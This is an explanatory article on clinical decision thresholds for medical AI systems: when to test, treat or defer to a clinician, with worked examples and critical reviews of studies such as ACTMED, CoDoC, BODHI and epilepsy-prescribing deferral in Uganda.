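When no test is available, a doctor should treat if the probability of disease is at least $H/(H+B)$. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer derived two thresholds for a doctor who can order one more test. The doctor should neither test nor treat if the probability is below the "testing" threshold, should treat without testing if it is above the "test-treatment" threshold, and should test if it is in between.

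Both thresholds come from comparing average gains. As before, $B$ is the benefit of treating someone with the disease and $H$ the harm of treating someone without it. The test has a sensitivity $Se$ (the share of people with the disease who test positive), a specificity $Sp$ (the share of people without it who test negative) and a burden $R$. For a patient whose probability of disease is $p$:

| Action | Average gain |
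|---|---|
| Do nothing | $0$ |
| Treat without testing | $pB - (1-p)H$ |
| Test, and treat if positive | $p\,Se\,B - (1-p)(1-Sp)H - R$ |

Testing is better than doing nothing when the last row is above zero, which means

$$p > \frac{(1-Sp)H + R}{(1-Sp)H + Se\,B}.$$

Treating without a test is better than testing when the second row is larger than the third:

$$p > \frac{Sp\,H - R}{Sp\,H + (1-Se)B}.$$

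Suppose that $B$ is 20, $H$ is 5, and a retinal photograph has a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.8 and a burden of 0.5. The testing threshold is then (1 + 0.5)/(1 + 18) = 0.079, and the test-treatment threshold is (4 − 0.5)/(4 + 2) = 0.583. Without the photograph, the only threshold would be 5/25 = 0.20, so a patient with a 15% chance of AMD would go untreated and one with a 40% chance would be treated. With the photograph available, the clinic photographs both patients before deciding whether to treat them.

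The burden has to be in the same unit as $B$ and $H$. *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* converts the harm that a test does to the patient into money and adds its price. A more burdensome test is worth doing for fewer patients:

| Burden of the test | Test from | Treat without testing from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.053 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 0.583 |
| 1 | 0.105 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.158 | 0.333 |
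| 2.8 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

The range of probabilities in which the test is worth doing disappears when the test's burden, $R$, reaches $(Se + Sp - 1)\,BH/(B+H)$, which is 2.8 here. If the burden is any higher, the clinic should go back to the single threshold.

Even a free test isn't useful for everyone, as the first row shows. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that Bayes' theorem leads to the same thresholds. A positive photograph multiplies the odds of disease by $Se/(1-Sp)$, or 4.5, which raises a patient's chance of AMD from 4% to 16%. That is still below the 20% threshold, so the clinic would do nothing whatever the photograph showed.

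*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* applies this reasoning to rural Burkina Faso. Malaria can kill a young child and the treatment is fairly cheap, so the treatment threshold is low. Where malaria is endemic and no test is available, a fever alone justifies treating a child. A rapid test makes sense only if a negative result would lead the clinician to withhold the drug.

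### The value of a result

The value of information is the average gain from deciding after seeing a result, minus the average gain from deciding now. It can't be negative for someone who uses the result correctly, because they can always ignore it. The next table gives the value of the photograph for different patients.

| Chance of AMD | After a positive result | After a negative result | Value of the result | Value minus burden |
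|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 16% | 0.5% | 0 | −0.5 |
| 10% | 33% | 1.4% | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| 20% | 53% | 3% | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 60% | 87% | 16% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 70% | 91% | 23% | 0 | −0.5 |

The photograph is most valuable when the model puts the probability of disease at 20%, where the clinic is undecided about treatment. The model is then 80% confident that the patient is healthy, but the photograph is worth nearly three times as much as it is at 50%, where the model is least sure of the label.

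A test can be worthless even when the model is as uncertain as possible. Suppose the clinic has a questionnaire with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6. For a patient with a 50% chance of AMD, a positive result would raise the probability to 64%, and a negative result would lower it to 33%. Both are above the 20% treatment threshold, so the clinic would treat the patient either way, and the questionnaire isn't worth the few minutes it takes.

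A test can be useful even when the model is confident. When Decision2Care missed a case of pancreatitis with high confidence, an enzyme result would have lowered its confidence enough for it to defer to the clinician, but a rule that triggers tests only at low confidence would not have triggered one.

Deferral fits into the same calculation if the clinic counts losses instead of gains. A missed case is then a loss of 20, and an unnecessary treatment is a loss of 5. Suppose a deferral is a loss of 1.8.

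| Chance of AMD | Report "healthy" | Report "AMD" | Photograph first | Defer | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.0 | 4.75 | 1.55 | 1.8 | Report "healthy" |
| 20% | 4.0 | 4.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | Photograph |
| 50% | 10.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.8 | Defer |
| 70% | 14.0 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 1.8 | Report "AMD" |

With these figures, the clinic should use the photograph between 7.9% and 30%, and defer between 30% and 64%. The photograph loses to deferral at higher probabilities because it misses one case in ten, which matters more when more of the patients have the disease. (The table assumes that the clinic acts on the photograph without deferring afterwards. If it can still defer an unclear result, the photograph is worth a little more.)

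### Uncertainty that a test can't reduce

If 100 people have identical, complete records and 30 of them have AMD, the best possible estimate for each person is 30%. Running the program again adds no evidence, and repeated runs can reproduce the same mistake. Only a new measurement on which the 30 differ from the 70 would improve the estimate.

Statisticians call uncertainty epistemic if more knowledge would reduce it, and aleatoric if it comes from randomness in the system. In a clinic, the line between the two depends on which tests are available, because a scan may remove uncertainty that no blood test can reduce.

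Removing four-fifths of the values lowered CACTUS's balanced accuracy by only 7 points. The original records also had gaps, so complete records might improve accuracy, but most of the uncertainty probably doesn't come from missing values. Graders assign the stages from retinal images, so a retinal photograph would probably help stage the woman's disease far more than a completed diet questionnaire.

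There is also some epistemic uncertainty that a test can't reduce. If the model learned from very few patients like her, it needs more training data, and another result from her may only add a number that the model can't interpret well. More data also can't give the model a correct label for the man with the inherited disease.

### Programs that choose the next test

*Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* (2026) argues that a program should choose measurements for each patient separately, because some measurements matter only for some patients. This approach is called active feature acquisition. An older way to reduce testing is to find one small set of measurements that works well enough for everybody.

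*Timely Clinical Diagnosis through Active Test Selection* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) describes ACTMED, a program of this kind. A language model first estimates the probability of disease from the patient's record. For each available test, it then generates several plausible results for this patient and re-estimates the probability given each one. ACTMED recommends the test whose simulated results shift the estimate most on average. A clinician reviews the suggestion and carries out the test, and the cycle repeats with the real result.

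The measure of a shift from $p$ to $q$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

For the patient with a 20% chance of AMD, the photograph would have a 34% chance of raising that probability to 53% and a 66% chance of lowering it to 3%. The information gain would be 0.27 nats in the first case and 0.13 in the second, so the expected gain is about 0.18 nats.

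The team tested ACTMED on existing datasets for chronic kidney disease, hepatitis C and diabetes, covering about 1,000 patients in total, with at most three tests per patient. Kidney disease was easy to diagnose with any method. For the other two diseases, ACTMED was more accurate than choosing tests at random, using a fixed set, or letting the language model choose. It was also more accurate than the same language model given every test result. Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues think that irrelevant results can mislead the model. If so, extra information can do harm even when the test is free.

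ACTMED stops when no remaining test is likely to shift the probability enough. In one hepatitis case, testing the liver enzyme AST had an expected gain of 0.316. After that result, no other test had an expected gain above 0.028. The gain from ALT, another liver enzyme, fell from 0.172 to 0.014, presumably because the two tests provide much of the same information. At the strictest setting, ACTMED used an average of 1.0 to 2.3 tests per patient instead of three, depending on the disease and the language model.

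A test that is expected to provide more information can be less useful for deciding on treatment. In the invented example, the photograph's expected information gain is more than 50% higher when the chance of AMD is 50% than when it is 20%, but its value for the treatment decision is almost two-thirds lower. ACTMED's stopping rule does account for a decision threshold, which the team set at 0.5. That threshold is right only if missing the disease and raising a false alarm are equally harmful.

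ACTMED also handles cost oddly. It divides the information gain by the logarithm of the test's cost, so a $1,000 test counts as only 1.5 times as expensive as a $100 test. If the prices were in cents, the ratio would be 1.25, so the choice of unit could change which test the program recommends. The choice didn't affect the results because every test in the experiments had the same cost.

Three clinicians and two senior medical students reviewed 450 of ACTMED's decisions in simulated cases and judged 94.5% of them reasonable. The study did not measure patient outcomes.

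The earlier choice between a price and a cap also arises in other programs. *Active Feature Acquisition by Distilling an Oracle Teacher* (2026) gives the program a budget and has it choose tests until the budget is spent. The program chooses the next test without judging whether it is worth doing, so a patient whose diagnosis is clear after one test may still get two more. *The Lagrangian Structure of Cost-Penalized Active Feature Acquisition* (2026) uses 2026 Medicare prices and penalises each dollar spent. It treats this penalty as equivalent to a limit on average spending per patient, much as a cap on errors implies a price for each error.

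*ActiveMedAgent* (2026) compares ways of choosing tests while keeping the diagnostic model the same, which is a fair design because any difference in accuracy must come from the choice of tests. Its measures include accuracy and the total cost of tests per correct diagnosis. The cost measure is useful only alongside accuracy, because a program that never orders a test would get a perfect score of zero on it.

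Most simple methods evaluate only the next test, so they can miss tests that are useful only in combination. For example, the level of a drug in the blood and the time of the last dose may each mean little without the other. *Sampling-guided exploration of active feature selection policies* instead uses reinforcement learning, with a reward that combines diagnostic accuracy and measurement cost. In principle, this lets a program learn that a test with no immediate benefit is worth ordering.

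All these methods also need a model that keeps several diagnoses under consideration, because a model that wrongly assigns 97% probability to one diagnosis will calculate that almost every test is useless. Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026) reports on a study in which Marc Succi and colleagues gave 29 written cases to 21 language models. The models were often much better at naming the final diagnosis than at keeping a broad list of alternatives.

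### CACTUS and its feature ranking

CACTUS, Aletheia and a framework from a group led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology are all designed to request missing information from the clinician. No published study has measured how any of the three affects patient outcomes.

Gherardini and colleagues suggest that CACTUS could combine its confidence score with a ranking of features and name the missing ones that would strengthen its confidence most. They propose this in their discussion but did not test it. The rank of a value, such as "age up", is the average difference between its weights $\sigma$ in the five stages, over all ten pairs of stages:

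$$\text{rank} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i<j}|\sigma_i - \sigma_j|.$$

A feature's rank is the average over its values. The ranking identifies useful features. CACTUS lost at most 5 points of balanced accuracy when it used only the nine top-ranked features, so a clinic could get most of the performance from a much shorter form.

It is less suited to choosing a test for one patient, because every patient gets the same ranking. The woman's record is nearly tied between stages 0 and 2, so she needs a feature that separates those two. In the real data, the dietary features changed most between stages 3 and 4. The weights below are invented for illustration.

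| Missing item | Weights in stages 0 to 4 | Rank score | Difference between stages 0 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diet | 1, 1, 1, 2, 6 | 2.2 | 0 |
| Genetic test | 1, 2, 3, 3, 3 | 1.0 | 2 |

The program would request the diet questionnaire first, although the questionnaire can't distinguish between the two stages. A better method for choosing what to request would compare only the stages that are still plausible, weight each possible answer by its probability, and subtract the burden of obtaining the answer. Mineral and multivitamin supplements came second and fourth in the published ranking, but asking about them may reveal little more than whether the patient already has a diagnosis.

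### Aletheia's fixed stages

Walusimbi, Oguti and colleagues (2026), in *Aletheia*, describe a small language model that runs offline on a laptop and is meant for Ugandan clinics with few doctors. The model first gives follow-up questions and a list of possible diagnoses marked as not yet ready to act on. After the clinician adds the answers, it recommends tests but does not confirm a diagnosis. It offers a likely diagnosis only after the clinician enters real test results.

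Every patient goes through the same stages, so the system never uses its confidence to decide whether to skip one. That is sensible given its calibration error of 27.5 points. But the fixed order means the system doesn't compare the value of a test with its burden. Each stage takes 40 to 60 seconds of computing, or two to three minutes for all three, and some clinical officers in rural Uganda have less than five minutes per patient.

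Aletheia is weakest at choosing tests, which the second stage depends on. Its recommendations matched the expected tests 20% of the time, compared with 70% for follow-up questions and 80% for the first diagnosis. Walusimbi and colleagues point out that the scoring counted some clinically acceptable tests as failures, so 20% is probably too low. The 80% figure comes from ten cases, which the team built from the same templates as most of the training data. Two clinicians on the team are trying the system on real cases, but without a formal study protocol. A study with at least 500 patients is planned.

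### The MIT framework for "humble" AI

MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* (March 2026) describes BODHI, a framework that would have a medical AI system check its own certainty. If its confidence is higher than the evidence supports, the system should request specific tests or history, or recommend a specialist. The framework comes from *Engineering framework for curiosity-driven and humble AI in clinical decision support* (Arslan and colleagues, 2026).

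According to the project's website, *BODHI Framework*, BODHI proceeds when it is confident about a routine case and considers alternatives when the case is complex. When it is uncertain, it asks for clarification, or passes the case to a human expert if the stakes are also high. These rules don't account for the burden of a test or the chance that an answer would change the decision.

Arslan and colleagues tested BODHI with two small language models on 200 written cases from HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult health questions. They ran each model five times.

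| Model | Responses with appropriate clarifying questions | Change in overall quality |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | from 7.8% to 97.3% | +16.6 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | from 0% to 73.5% | +2.2 points |

The second model went from asking no clarifying questions to asking them in almost three-quarters of its responses, but response quality hardly improved. Getting a model to ask questions is evidently much easier than getting it to make good use of them. The first column doesn't show whether the answers would have changed a decision, and a clinician who gets questions about 97% of patients may stop reading them.

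(The reported effect sizes are misleading too. For the rise from 7.8% to 97.3%, the paper gives a Cohen's $d$ of 16.38, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the data. With yes-or-no outcomes at those two rates, comparing individual responses would give about 4. The larger figure probably comes from the averages of the five runs, which vary much less than individual cases do.)

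The project's website labels the part of BODHI that asks questions "Validated" because of these results. Maximin Lange, one of BODHI's researchers, was more cautious, telling Managed Healthcare Executive in July 2026 that it was still a research framework, tested only on written cases. MIT News reported in March that the team was working on introducing it to clinicians at the Beth Israel Lahey Health hospitals.

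## Deciding whether to refer to a specialist

Anyone who sets a threshold using only the model's confidence assumes that the clinician will do better on the cases the model defers. But a case that is hard for the model may be even harder for the clinician. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, give the example of a melanoma without pigment. A model may be unreliable on these tumours, but if the clinician misses them even more often, the patient is better off with the model's uncertain answer.

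### Counting the clinician's mistakes

Chow's rule uses a single figure, $d$, for the harm of deferring. To bring in human error, split it in two. Let $e$ be the probability that the clinician gets a case like this one wrong, $k$ the burden of the review itself, and $c$ the harm of a wrong diagnosis, whoever makes it. Deferral then has an expected loss of $ec + k$, and the clinic should accept a label with probability $p$ when

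$$(1-p)\,c \le ec + k, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p \ge 1 - e - \frac{k}{c}.$$

Suppose that a wrong diagnosis is a loss of 100, and that a calibrated model gives a patient's most probable diagnosis 80%.

| Option | Chance of error | Burden of review | Accept the label from | Expected loss for this patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the label | 20% | 0 | | 20 |
| Send to a generalist | 25% | 2 | 0.73 | 27 |
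| Send to a specialist | 5% | 5 | 0.90 | 10 |

If the generalist is the only clinician available, the clinic should accept the model's label. A clinic that ignored the generalist's mistakes would set the threshold at 0.98 and refer the patient to the generalist, which would raise the expected loss from 20 to 27. A specialist makes few enough mistakes to justify a referral, even though the appointment is more than twice as burdensome as one with the generalist.

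The specialist's error rate must be measured on cases like this one. If the specialist is wrong about 5% of all patients but 20% of those the model finds difficult, the threshold for the difficult ones is 0.75, and the clinic keeps the model's label for this patient. The rule applies only to cases within the model's scope, so the clinic should refer the man with the inherited disease to anyone with a reasonable chance of recognising it, whatever probability the model gives.

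Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove that when reviews carry no penalty, the model should defer if its top probability is no higher than the expert's chance of being right about the case. A penalty for each review can be added to the rule. Their proof allows the expert to have information that the model lacks, which is often the reason to refer. An eye specialist can examine the woman's retinas, so her half-empty record hinders the specialist less than the program.

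When a missed disease does more harm than a false alarm, the clinic needs to know both the specialist's miss rate and false-alarm rate. The clinic can then treat the specialist as one more test, with a sensitivity, a specificity and a burden, and the two testing thresholds of Pauker and Kassirer apply unchanged. With the earlier harms of 100 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm and 2 for a deferral, the clinic deferred when the probability of disease was between 0.02 and 0.80, but that range assumed the specialist never erred. If the specialist misses 10% of diseased patients and wrongly diagnoses 10% of healthy ones, the range shrinks to between 0.033 and 0.37. At a probability of 0.50, a referral has an expected loss of 7.5, mostly because the specialist would miss some of the diseased patients, while reporting "disease" has an expected loss of 5.

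### Learning to defer

In practice nobody knows $e$ for each kind of case, so researchers have tried to learn it from data. Madras and colleagues called this approach learning to defer. Their program produces a diagnosis and a decision $s_i$ for each patient $i$, where $s_i$ is 1 if the case goes to the clinician and 0 if it doesn't. Training minimises the loss of the whole system:

$$\sum_i \Bigl[(1-s_i)\,\ell_i^{\text{model}} + s_i\,\ell_i^{\text{clinician}}\Bigr].$$

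The total loss includes the model's loss on each patient it decides and the clinician's loss on each patient it refers, and the builder can add a fixed penalty for every referral. Madras and colleagues show that older methods, which use a constant in place of the clinician's loss, are a special case in which the clinician is equally reliable on every patient. They also point out that if doctors' decisions are biased against some group, a less biased model should defer less often for patients in that group.

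This total is difficult to minimise directly because it jumps whenever a decision flips. Mozannar and Sontag replaced it with a smoother loss that treats "defer" as one more label. If $q_y$ is the probability that the network gives to the true diagnosis $y$, and $m$ is the clinician's diagnosis, the loss for one patient is

$$-\log q_y \;-\; [m=y]\,\log q_{\text{defer}},$$

where the bracket is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 otherwise. When the clinician was wrong, the network can lower its loss only by giving more probability to the true diagnosis. When the clinician was right, it can also do so by giving more to "defer". Take a kind of patient for whom stage 2 is correct 60% of the time and the clinician is right 80% of the time. With enough data, the outputs settle at 0.6/1.8 = 33% for stage 2 and 0.8/1.8 = 44% for "defer", so the program refers the patient, as the rule requires.

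A simpler method is to train the classifier alone, train a second model to predict when the clinician will be right, and defer when the clinician is more likely to be right than the classifier. Mozannar and Sontag object that the classifier then can't adapt to the clinician. They describe two groups of patients, one of which the clinician always diagnoses correctly. A simple classifier trained on all the patients may fit neither group well, but one trained together with the deferral rule can concentrate on the group the clinician sometimes misdiagnoses. That classifier may do poorly on the cases the clinician handles well, which matters if the clinician is unavailable.

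For every training case, both methods need the patient's data, the true diagnosis, and a clinician's conclusion about the same patient. Hospitals seldom have all three. The clinician's diagnosis is often the only one on file, and treating it as the true diagnosis makes clinicians appear to be always right. Neither of the early papers had a full set of real medical decisions. Madras and colleagues simulated the decision-makers, and Mozannar and Sontag used simulated experts for their chest X-rays.

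*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) describes a training method meant to reduce the number of expert results needed. Ordinary training with several experts needs every expert's result on every case, so quadrupling the cases quadruples the results needed. The new method chooses which results to request. If one of the rules the program can learn is perfect, quadrupling the cases only about doubles the results needed.

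### CoDoC

The best-known medical test of the idea is CoDoC, from a team mostly at Google and Google DeepMind. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) designed it for diagnostic models that a hospital can't alter, since regulators usually approve them in a fixed form. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* appeared in *Nature Medicine* in 2023.

For each past case, CoDoC uses the model's score from 0 to 1, the clinician's opinion, and whether the patient had the disease. It never uses the image. It groups the cases by whether the patient had the disease and what the clinician thought, then estimates how scores are distributed in each of the four groups. From these distributions it calculates how much better or worse the clinician does than the model at each score, and it defers wherever the clinician does better. A separate setting controls how much sensitivity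 counts relative to specificity. Typically, CoDoC accepts very low scores as "no disease" and very high ones as "disease", and sends a band in the middle to the clinician.

The edges of that band are hard to place when few patients have the disease, because many pairs of cut-offs do equally well on the available cases. CoDoC smooths the four distributions first, which gives the band definite edges. With tens of thousands of cases, this performed almost the same as a plain search for the best cut-offs, but it did better on an American dataset with only 26 cancers to learn from.

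The main test used mammograms of 25,856 women from two English screening centres. In Britain two readers examine each mammogram, and a third opinion may settle disagreements. Biopsies confirmed cancer in 414 of the women within 39 months. Because that period is longer than the three years between screenings, the count includes cancers found well after the mammogram, which makes every method's sensitivity look low.

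| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for fewer false positives | 68.3% | 96.9% |
| CoDoC with double reading, set for more detections | 71.0% | 95.1% |

With the first CoDoC setting, the number of readings per woman fell from 2.1 to 0.7, cutting the workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues also report 25% fewer false positives with no increase in missed cancers. The specificities in the table imply a smaller drop in false positives of about 20%, from 3.9% to 3.1% of women without cancer. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women, which also fits the smaller figure. A 20% drop would still be a large benefit for a screening programme, on top of the saved work.

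The second setting is less clearly an improvement. The team calls its specificity "non-inferior" to double reading, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 percentage points. The actual drop was 1 point, which means about 10 more false alarms and half an extra cancer detected per 1,000 women. The harm figures are meant for deciding whether roughly 18 false alarms per extra cancer detected is acceptable.

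When CoDoC deferred to a single reader, it needed only 0.15 readings per woman and had a specificity of 96.5%. Its sensitivity was 64.4%, about 3 points lower than that of double reading, so it would miss roughly one more cancer in every 2,000 women. The team still describes this setup as more accurate than double reading.

On an American dataset with a different model, CoDoC matched the radiologists' sensitivity of 96.7%, raised specificity from 84.5% to 90.9% and halved the number of readings. Only about 30 women in that test had cancer, so one more miss would have lowered the sensitivity by 3 percentage points.

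### When no deferral rule helps

The tuberculosis results directly test whether a human reader adds anything. Dvijotham and colleagues used chest X-rays from 23,954 people at three screening centres in Dhaka, half of them for training. Five commercial programs and a group of three radiologists had each judged who needed a laboratory test for tuberculosis, and everyone had taken the test. With three of the programs, CoDoC cut false positives by 5% to 15% at about the same sensitivity. It referred one X-ray in every three or four to a radiologist.

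With the other two programs, CoDoC was no better than the program alone. To find out whether any rule based on the score could have helped, the team let CoDoC use up to ten separate deferral bands and trained it on the test cases themselves, which gave it an unfair advantage. It still gained almost nothing. There was hardly any score at which the radiologists were usefully better than these two programs.

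A clinician who performs worse than a model overall can still be a useful fallback. One of the three programs that improved had already beaten the radiologists on both sensitivity (90.9% against 89.4%) and specificity (65.6% against 62.4%). Deferring to the radiologists still helped because they were better in part of the program's score range. A clinic therefore has to compare the model with the clinician at each score.

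All of these results come from simulations on old records. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, call the research "purely theoretical" and state that none of it took place in real clinical settings. When CoDoC deferred a case, the team used the conclusion that readers had reached years earlier in ordinary work, rather than sending the case to a clinician. Readers might have behaved differently if they had known that CoDoC had deferred the case to them. The team calls for prospective studies to confirm the benefit.

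CoDoC is also limited because the only information it uses about a patient is the model's score. In the English data, it deferred more often for women over 70, on whom the model did badly. It didn't have their ages, but their scores tended to fall in the deferral band. A program like CoDoC would accept the model's label for the man with the inherited disease, because his score for late AMD is 97%.

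### When specialists can see only some of the patients

So far we have assumed that the clinic can refer everyone for whom a referral is worthwhile. Often specialists have time for only a fixed share of cases, and that share then sets the threshold. Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, prove that it is best to refer the cases where the specialist's accuracy exceeds the model's by the most, rather than those where the model is least confident.

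The table shows 1,000 invented patients.

| Kind of case | Patients | Model right | Specialist right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred scans | 100 | 55% | 60% | 5 points |
| Uncommon but recognisable signs | 100 | 65% | 95% | 30 points |
| Missing test results | 200 | 80% | 95% | 15 points |
| Typical cases | 600 | 97% | 98% | 1 point |

A clinic with 100 specialist appointments prevents 5 errors if it refers the cases where the model is least confident, which are the blurred scans, and 30 if it refers the patients with uncommon signs. The specialist can't read the blurred scans either, so a repeat scan would probably help those patients more.

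The number of specialist appointments a clinic offers implies how many reviews it treats as equal to one wrong diagnosis. With 200 appointments, the clinic refers everyone with uncommon signs and half of those with missing results. One more appointment would prevent 0.15 errors, so by stopping at 200 the clinic treats an error as equal to about 7 reviews. If its doctors think an error is as bad as 50 reviews, a referral is justified whenever it lowers the chance of error by more than 2 percentage points, and the clinic should have 400 appointments. A manager can use this calculation to argue for more specialist time, or against it if the doctors' figure is lower than the implied one.

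In the version that Wu and colleagues analyse, each decision-maker must take exactly its planned share of cases. A clinic should treat the specialist's share as a maximum. Otherwise, in a quiet week, it would refer patients whom the model diagnoses better than the specialist does, just to fill empty appointments.

Appointments also run out unevenly. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, let the threshold move with the backlog. Their rule defers a case when the expected harm of accepting the answer is larger than the cost of the review plus the extra waiting it causes. Suppose that an error is a loss of 100, a review 2 and each day of waiting 0.5, and that a specialist gets through one case a day. If nobody else joins the queue later, the thresholds are as follows:

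| Cases already waiting | Loss from waiting | Accept the label from |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 20 | 0.78 |

If more patients will join the queue, each new referral delays them too, so the thresholds should be even lower. A patient whose label has a probability of 85% would therefore see the specialist on a quiet day but not on a busy one. This follows from the arithmetic, but the clinic would need to record the backlog with each decision so that it could later explain why two similar patients had different care.

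Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that a clinic with a deferral rule finds out whether a label was right only if it refers the case. If a few early results make the model look more accurate than it is at some confidence level, the clinic stops referring cases at that level and never discovers its mistake. Their program guards against this by using an estimate of the model's accuracy close to the lowest that the reviews so far allow, so it refers more cases at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

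Saketos and colleagues tested the rule in simulations that included medical exam questions. Tracking the queue made a large difference once reviews fell behind. But they assume that the experts are always right, which is the flaw this calculation was supposed to remove. Adding $e$ to their formula would lower every threshold in the table.

### Epilepsy prescribing in Uganda

Specialists are scarce in countries like Uganda, where general clinicians treat much of the epilepsy. In *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built a system that reads a patient's clinic notes and proposes a combination of drugs from a list of ten. They tested it on the records of two groups of Ugandan referral-centre patients, 699 in total and mostly children.

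The system learns from only 50 patients. A language model proposes prescriptions, compares them with what the doctor chose, and writes lessons from its mistakes into its own instructions. Fifteen rounds of this produce 15 versions of the instructions. The model then proposes three prescriptions with each of the five versions that do best on another 20 patients, and a weighted vote turns these proposals into a probability for each prescription. When the proposals differ between versions, confidence is low and the case goes to a specialist.

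| Visits accepted | Agreement with the doctor, first group | Agreement with the doctor, second group |
|---|---|---|
| Most confident 25% | 96% | 99% |
| Most confident 50% | 90% | 95% |
| All | 70% | 75% |

Rajesh and colleagues suggest that each clinic set its threshold according to how many patients its specialists can review. If they can see half the patients, the system handles the other half, and its prescriptions match the doctor's 90% to 95% of the time.

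Agreement with the doctor is weak evidence of the system's skill because doctors usually left the drugs unchanged at follow-up visits, 85% of the time in the first group and 77% in the second. In the same analysis, the system matched the doctor at 82% of the first group's visits, with three attempts at each, so copying the last prescription would have done slightly better. When the doctor did change the drugs, one of the three proposals was right only 39% of the time in the first group and 56% in the second. The results by confidence level don't separate repeats from changes, so the more confident half may consist largely of patients whose drugs stayed the same.

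The benchmark also treats the doctor's prescription as always correct, so it counts a better prescription as a mistake and a copy of a poor one as a success. Rajesh and colleagues acknowledge that local prescriptions reflect which drugs are in stock and affordable as well as what is best for the patient.

In the team's own audit, two neurologists reviewed 60 visits by 20 patients. The team had picked 13 of these patients because an earlier, simpler version of the system had got their prescriptions wrong by this standard. The neurologists still found the system's proposals acceptable in 104 of 120 judgements. Reading its reasoning first may have swayed them, but many of the "errors" were evidently choices that another specialist would accept.

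A threshold based on agreement can therefore save specialists' time by identifying cases where a specialist would probably write the same prescription, but it can't show that patients do well. The team picked the thresholds after the fact, on the test records, and says the system isn't validated for prescribing on its own. They would require a clinician to oversee every recommendation in any real use, so someone, though perhaps not a specialist, would still have to check the half of cases where the model is confident.

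### Do clinicians know when to pass a case on?

A generalist who gets a deferred case can refer it to a specialist, which makes the generalist a much better fallback, provided he or she can tell which cases are too difficult. In the first example, the generalist was wrong 25% of the time, and deferral had an expected loss of 27, compared with 20 for accepting the label. Suppose the generalist feels sure about 60% of the deferred patients and refers the other 40% to the specialist, who is still wrong 5% of the time.

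| How well the generalist's confidence works | Errors when sure | Expected loss of deferring |
|---|---|---|
| Separates easy cases from hard ones | 10% | 2 + 6 + 4 = 12 |
| Has no relation to accuracy | 25% | 2 + 15 + 4 = 21 |

The three terms are the generalist's review, the generalist's errors, and the specialist's reviews and errors. If the generalist has good self-knowledge, sending the patient to the generalist is clearly better than accepting the model's label, and only two patients in five go on to the specialist. Without that self-knowledge, accepting the label is slightly better.

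Phillips and colleagues reviewed research for NIST in which people judged their accuracy on single decisions better than their overall accuracy. This is somewhat encouraging, though much of the research concerns areas such as eyewitness memory and face recognition rather than medicine. In a study of face perception, people who couldn't predict their scores still gave lower estimates for harder tasks. People also often know when they have just made a mistake, even if nobody tells them.

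So a clinic should estimate $e$ by comparing its doctors' past diagnoses with biopsies or later outcomes, not by asking the doctors how often they are wrong. A doctor's doubt about a particular patient is better evidence than such a general self-estimate, and is a sensible reason to refer that patient.

It may also matter when the clinic asks the doctor about this doubt. An eyewitness's confidence predicts accuracy if little time has passed and nobody has influenced the witness, but less well after questioning and delay. By analogy, a doctor should probably record a diagnosis and a level of confidence before seeing the machine's label or talking to a colleague. A persuasive explanation given afterwards is weaker evidence, because people in experiments have readily given reasons for choices they never made.

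## Testing the threshold on local patients

A clinic can account for the harm of errors, the burden of tests and the specialist's own mistakes, and still end up with a bad threshold, because the calculation relies on probabilities that someone usually measured on other patients. Before the program labels anyone, the clinic should check how often its accepted labels are right locally:

1. Collect recent local patients whose true diagnoses are known, and apply the same scope checks as in practice.
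2. Divide them at random into two samples, keeping all of a patient's scans together, and choose the threshold on one of the samples.
3. Freeze the threshold and the model version, then count the right labels among the accepted cases in the other sample.
4. Calculate a lower confidence bound for the share of accepted labels that are right. Use the threshold only if the bound reaches the target.

The last step accounts for chance. If 57 of 60 accepted labels are right, the observed accuracy is 95%, but a model that is right only 90% of the time would do at least that well in about one in seven samples of that size.

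### How many cases it takes

With a one-sided 95% confidence bound, a model whose true share of right labels is below the target should pass at most 5% of the time. The exact (Clopper-Pearson) method calculates the bound directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose the target is 95% and the sample contains no errors. A model that is right 95% of the time gets $m$ labels right in a row with probability $0.95^m$, which first drops below 5% at $m = 59$. The clinic therefore needs 59 accepted cases without an error. If the model accepts half of the patients, the clinic needs about 118 patients in the second sample.

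Wilson's method is a common approximation. For $m$ accepted cases and an observed share $\hat p$ of right labels, the lower bound is

$$L = \frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2m} - z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{m} + \frac{z^2}{4m^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{m}},$$

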